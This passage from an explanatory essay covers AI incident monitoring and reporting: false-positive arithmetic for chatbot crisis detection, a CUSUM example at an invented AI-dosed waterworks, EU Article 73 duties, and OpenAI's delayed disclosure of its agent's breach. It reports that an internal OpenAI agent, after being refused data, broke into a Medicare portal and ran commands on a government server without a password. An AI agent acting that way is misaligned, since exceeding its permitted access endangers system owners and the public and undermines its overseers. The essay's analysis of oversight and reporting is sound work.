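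The company also reported that a newer model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that fell short of its standards. Clinicians who compared that model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers, though they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of the ratings. These results about the model's answers are encouraging, but they don't measure how the people who read them fared afterwards.

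### Why most flags are wrong

False alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as in medical screening, especially when the condition is rare. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is in a crisis and the detection system has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 of every 100 people in a crisis. Its specificity is 99 per cent, so it passes over 99 of every 100 people who aren't.

Among 100,000 users, 100 are in a crisis and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 999 people. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

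90 / (90 + 999) = 0.083, or about 8 per cent

The general formula, with p for the proportion of people in a crisis, is:

share right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

At OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent, only about 6 per cent of the same system's flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives.

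The same arithmetic affects published estimates. The system above flags 1.089 per cent of users, almost 11 times the true figure of 0.1 per cent. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this:

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the right values, the estimate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. If the analyst takes the specificity to be 99.1 per cent instead of 99, the estimate becomes 0.21 per cent. An error of a tenth of a percentage point roughly doubles the estimate, so a company that publishes such figures should publish the error rates too.

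Testing the flagged users a second time makes the remaining flags more likely to be right. If a second test with the same accuracy examined the 1,089 flagged users and made independent mistakes, it would flag 81 of the people in a crisis and about 10 others, so 89 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. But the two tests together would miss 19 of the 100 people in a crisis, compared with 10 for the first test alone. Two programs that read the same conversation will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

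As with warnings about water, the accuracy needed depends on the action taken afterward. Showing a helpline number to 999 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would be frightening and sometimes dangerous.

### The privacy objection

To find people in a crisis, a company has to analyse conversations that many users thought were private. It then holds a very sensitive record about each person it flags, and at the accuracy above, 92 per cent of those records are wrong. A thief, an employer or a court might later obtain these records. People who know that a program is looking for signs of suicidal thoughts may also stop mentioning such thoughts, and so lose a source of help.

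An automatic count adds no human reader, because the chatbot already has to process the text to answer. The count could still leave a list of individual flags, but measuring harm rarely requires keeping one. To learn whether an update has made conversations worse, a company needs only daily totals for the old and new models. It can delete the flags once it has counted them, and ask for volunteers when it needs people to read whole conversations or follow users over time.

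Totals don't show who was harmed, so they aren't enough to help those people. A very small count, such as one person in a small village, may still identify someone, so organisations often withhold counts below a minimum such as 10. This hides the small groups that most need checking. Adding several months together can bring the count above the minimum, but this delays finding the problem.

Not monitoring use at all also harms people. Without monitoring, OpenAI would have had to wait for outsiders to convince it that its update was harmful. The reasonable compromise is to collect anonymous counts routinely and require a much stronger reason before singling anyone out. When a system intervenes in one person's conversation, it should start with the least intrusive help, such as showing a helpline number in the chat.

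### Ten days of complaints at the waterworks

The waterworks can begin by counting water-quality complaints each day, which requires no names. It normally averages 6 a day and wants to notice if the average rises to 9. A simple daily limit would not work well because complaints vary too much. Even when nothing is wrong, a day with 11 or more complaints happens by chance about once every three weeks.

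The works therefore uses a CUSUM, the kind of running total that can also detect a slowly drifting dose. This version is for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when events occur independently at a steady average rate:

new total = old total + today's complaints − k, or zero if the result is negative

The reference value k is the count that is equally likely under both averages. With a normal average of 6 and a raised average of 9:

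k = (9 − 6) / ln(9 / 6) = 3 / ln(1.5) ≈ 7.4

A day with 8 or more complaints is evidence for the higher average and adds to the total, while a day with 7 or fewer reduces the total. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 10. In this invented run, the average rises on day 5.

| Day | Complaints | Change (complaints − 7.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
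| 4 | 6 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 8 | +0.6 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 11 | +3.6 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 9 | +1.6 | 7.4 |
| 9 | 8 | +0.6 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 10 | +2.6 | **10.6: alarm** |

No single day would have worried anyone. A limit of 5 would have sounded the alarm on day 7, but lower limits also produce more false alarms. These are approximate averages:

| Alarm limit | Time between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 9 |
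|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 weeks | 4 |
| 10 | 1 year | 7 |
| 15 | 7 years | 10 |

The works chooses 10 because each alarm takes a day to investigate, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously if they went off every six weeks. The figures assume that complaints are independent. False alarms will be more frequent if residents of one street encourage each other to phone, so the works counts several calls about the same incident as one.

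When the alarm sounds, the duty manager switches the pump to the conventional controller. Staff then sort the complaints by zone. From day 5 to day 10 the works received 55 complaints, when 36 would be normal. Of these, 20 came from zone 7 instead of the usual 3, and 35 came from the other 11 zones combined instead of the usual 33. A separate chart for each zone would probably have revealed the rise in zone 7 sooner. But 12 charts with the same false-alarm rate would produce 12 times as many false alarms, so each would need a stricter limit.

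According to the records, the agent's supplier installed an update on day 5, and the dose rose that day from 0.9 to 1.05 units. Both doses are within the normal range, so neither set off the trip. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the dose is responsible. A fall in complaints after the switch wouldn't prove it either, because alarms tend to follow a run of unusually high counts, and counts often return to normal afterward anyway.

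Staff therefore test taps in zone 7 and in zone 8, which receives the same water through newer pipes. Only the samples from zone 7 contain rust. In the laboratory, water at the higher dose loosens rust from a piece of zone 7's old pipe, but water at the normal dose does not. The 20 people who complained are probably only some of those with brown water, so the works now has to find the others among the zone's 5,000 residents.

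## Reporting the failure to authorities

Nobody went to hospital because of the brown water in zone 7, so the waterworks can probably deal with it alone. The earlier one-hour overdose put three people in hospital, so the waterworks has to find out whether the law requires a report. This depends partly on how serious the failure was, which staff can judge better afterwards than when they first graded the hazard.

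### Grading the failure after it happens

The original grade was a prediction, so staff should give the failure two new grades on the same scale. The actual grade covers the harm known so far, and the potential grade covers the harm that only luck prevented.

To find the potential grade, staff work out what would have happened without each lucky circumstance, such as an operator happening to glance at a screen. They can leave a protection in the calculation if it worked as designed and has passed its drills.

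In the invented overdose, nobody is known to be ill at 09:05, so the actual grade is Negligible. By the evening three people are in hospital, and the actual grade is Critical. Staff learn that a man in zone 1 who has dialysis at home had put off that morning's session to see his dentist. His doctors say the overdosed water could have killed him, which makes the potential grade Catastrophic. Staff at the works had graded this sensor fault Critical because none of them had thought of dialysis, so they raise that grade too.

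The higher of the two new grades decides who hears about the failure. People in danger and the health authority come first, whatever the grade. For everyone else, the works could use these limits:

| Higher grade | Whom the works tells | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The chief executive, the agent's supplier and every regulator that may have a right to know | Within an hour |
| Critical | The same people | The same day |
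| Marginal | The head of water quality and the supplier | The next working day |
| Negligible | Nobody immediately; staff log it for a monthly review | Within a week |

Anyone should be able to raise a grade on suspicion, but lowering one should require evidence and the approval of someone who does not run the system. The grades don't replace the legal tests, which have their own definitions and mostly don't cover near misses.

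### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where the incident occurred. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to an outcome listed below. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warns that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026.

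| Limb | Outcome | Latest time to report after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A person's death | 10 days |
| (a) | Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| (b) | Serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| (c) | Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is "widespread" (roughly, if it harms people in several member states) |
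| (d) | Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

Limb (b) covers only disruptions that are both serious and irreversible. If a town lost its water for a day, the disruption would be serious, but a provider could argue that it was not irreversible because the supply was restored.

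The provider must investigate without delay, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider can stop an agent without altering it, but retraining might alter it, so the provider should report the failure before retraining it and keep a copy of the faulty version. The authority has seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

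### Indirect harm, rights and the clock

The word "indirectly" covers cases in which a person acts on the system's mistake and harm follows. Suppose an agent misreads a laboratory result, an employee trusts the agent and tells customers that the water is safe, and a customer falls ill. The employee made the final decision, but the agent's mistake still led to the illness. A provider can ask whether the harm would probably have occurred without the system's mistake, and whether such a mistake could foreseeably cause that kind of harm. If a resident tripped while hurrying to read a correct warning, the injury would fail the second test.

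Fundamental rights are harder because limb (c), unlike the others, does not include the word "serious". Read literally, it covers even a single unlawful refusal of a benefit. It also requires a legal judgement that a court might take years to confirm. If a benefits program wrongly refuses far more claimants from a minority than from everyone else, the provider should report once a competent lawyer thinks discrimination is reasonably likely, without waiting for a ruling. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies assessing the threshold uniformly as a key difficulty for the whole regime.

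The start of the reporting period can also be disputed. A provider may learn of an illness on Monday, suspect its system on Thursday and confirm the link two weeks later. If the period started only on confirmation, a slow investigation would extend the deadline, and the outer limit would achieve little. The cautious approach is to count from the first day anyone responsible knew of the harm and had a reason to suspect the system. Even this rule rewards a provider for not looking for harm, because the period doesn't start until someone knows of it.

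A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The law firm Freshfields explains that the provider's duties pass to the deployer if the deployer cannot reach the provider, including when the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours.

### Draft guidance and an uncertain start date

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) announced a draft for comment that September, but no final version seems to have followed by November 2026. The draft does not cover the separate duty on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025).

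It is unclear whether Article 73 already applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, but the reporting duty concerns high-risk systems, whose rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The more natural reading is that a provider has nothing to report until the rules that make its system high-risk apply, though one could argue that lawmakers postponed only the requirements for building these systems, not the reporting duty. A provider that learns of a death before those rules apply should report it anyway, because an unnecessary report is more useful to the authority than no report.

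### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In 2026 Australia had no law requiring an AI company to report what its agent had done. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

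| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, grade the incident "low" in impact and take the portal offline |
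| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to notify anyone in Australia, including at least 29 days after it knew of the failure. It wrote that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

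At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told those affected much sooner. He said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people even when it has only partial information, and to use the right channels. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

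In September the deputy prime minister described the agents' visits to three other government websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But by the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state sites.

The "low" grade was defensible as a grade of actual harm, since the agent seems to have seen only aggregate statistics and internal files. It was much too low as a grade of potential harm, because an outsider had been able to run instructions on a government server. The low grade probably also slowed the response. The agency's security chief planned to brief the minister's office at a regular catch-up, and a written briefing on 18 September said that the breach had no regulatory implications. Six days later the prime minister was answering questions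 about it in New York. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), he calls the direct implications minor but the issue serious, in effect grading actual and potential harm separately.

In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

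### Four other reporting duties

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to meet a legal duty to report serious incidents. California and New York have laws for developers of the largest models, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has a standing order on crashes. The table simplifies all four. New York and NHTSA have both amended their rules, so a company should check the current text before relying on a deadline.

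| Rule | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | A model's involvement in a serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
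| California's S.B. 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
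| NHTSA's crash order, 2025 version | The manufacturers and operators it names | A crash with the automation in use shortly before, if for example someone dies or goes to hospital, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of fully automated vehicles | NHTSA |

The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably not have met California's definition. The Code of Practice comes closer to covering it. If the breach had occurred in the EU and counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day reporting deadline would have passed by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

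A short deadline doesn't ensure that a report is honest. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA when an earlier version of the crash order required the first report within one day.

Reports written for four different laws are hard to compare, which makes it hard to count how often one kind of failure occurs. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) proposes a voluntary common list of 29 items, seven of them compulsory. The list covers the severity of the event, the kind of harm it caused and who was harmed. The severity item builds on the OECD's existing terms, which include "hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to harm, so the framework covers near misses, which most of the legal duties do not. Because these terms set no numerical thresholds, a reporter should attach its own severity scale.

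### Early and incomplete, or late and complete

A company that reports early will sometimes be wrong. It may alarm people over nothing, point investigators to the wrong cause, or have to retract a figure that newspapers have already printed. An authority that receives hundreds of incomplete reports may also miss an urgent one.

The Medicare case shows the danger of waiting to report. The weakness in the portal stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 34 of those days. Anyone else who found it could have used it too. Services Australia didn't need a finished investigation to take the portal offline. One sentence saying that outsiders could run instructions through the public interface would have been enough to start checking.

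Early reporting is therefore better whenever the recipient can act to prevent harm. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The first report must separate what the reporter knows, suspects and doesn't know. An omission that makes the event look milder, like Cruise's, differs from a gap that the reporter discloses.

The sender should also confirm that a person has read the report. OpenAI's email sat in an inbox that nobody was monitoring constantly, and a phone call might have saved a day and a half.

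### Fear of liability

A company's lawyers may reasonably object that an early report could become evidence in a lawsuit or a prosecution. Without a legal duty to report, that concern can be enough to stop the company from doing so. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying was at their own discretion, and both said they would welcome a law.

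An agency that receives a report can also have reasons to keep it quiet. The Services Australia security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. A few days of confidentiality can protect a system while staff repair it, but after that it mainly prevents other agencies from checking whether they have the same weakness.

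US pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Australia may do something similar for AI companies that report in time, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

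A company that reports a failure should be protected from the regulator's penalties, but injured people should still be free to claim compensation. Otherwise victims would bear their losses while everybody else learned from the failure. The company should lose this protection if it conceals something. Regulators can publish the causes of reported failures, without names, so that other operators can look for them.

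### Is the overdose reportable?

In this invented example, the agent entered service in January 2028, counts as high-risk, and overdosed the water on 7 March 2028.

The overdose qualifies as serious harm to health under the Commission's draft guidance, because three people stayed in hospital. The other grounds for reporting do not appear to apply. Nobody has died, the water supply was not irreversibly disrupted, and the works knows of no damage to property or the river and no breach of rights. The deadline for the report, counted from the day of the overdose, is 22 March.

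An exception might apply to operators of critical infrastructure that already report under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that, under the draft guidance, they would use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. NIS2 covers drinking water and requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. But the text of Article 73 makes the exception depend on whether the provider has an equivalent duty, and the works may have such a duty even if the software company that supplies its agent does not. The two organisations send the same facts to both authorities without settling this first.

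The works phoned the health authority at 09:05 and the supplier at 09:30. At 16:00 the supplier sends this first report, which the works has checked:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | The supplier, with a named contact at the works who answers at any hour |
| System | The dosing agent, with its version number |
| Event | The agent added too much disinfectant from 08:00 to 09:00, when an operator switched the pump to a conventional controller |
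| Known harm | Five people have seen a doctor, and two of them are in hospital |
| People exposed | About 15,000 in zones 1 to 3, plus visitors |
| Severity | Actual: provisionally Critical, because a third person may need a hospital bed. Potential: Catastrophic, because a dialysis patient avoided exposure by chance. The scale is attached |
| Suspected cause | A sensor that reads too low; not confirmed |
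| Protection so far | Warnings delivered to 5,400 of 6,000 households; staff are visiting the rest |
| Not known | Whether anyone outside the three zones drank the water, and whether other customers' agents have the same fault |
| Evidence | The agent is off and unaltered; staff have kept the sensor and the records |
| Next report | 16:00 tomorrow, or at once if anyone dies |

The report contains no patients' names, because the authority doesn't need them to decide what to do. On the third day, after learning of the case from the wedding, the supplier sends a correction to report that people outside the three zones also drank the water.
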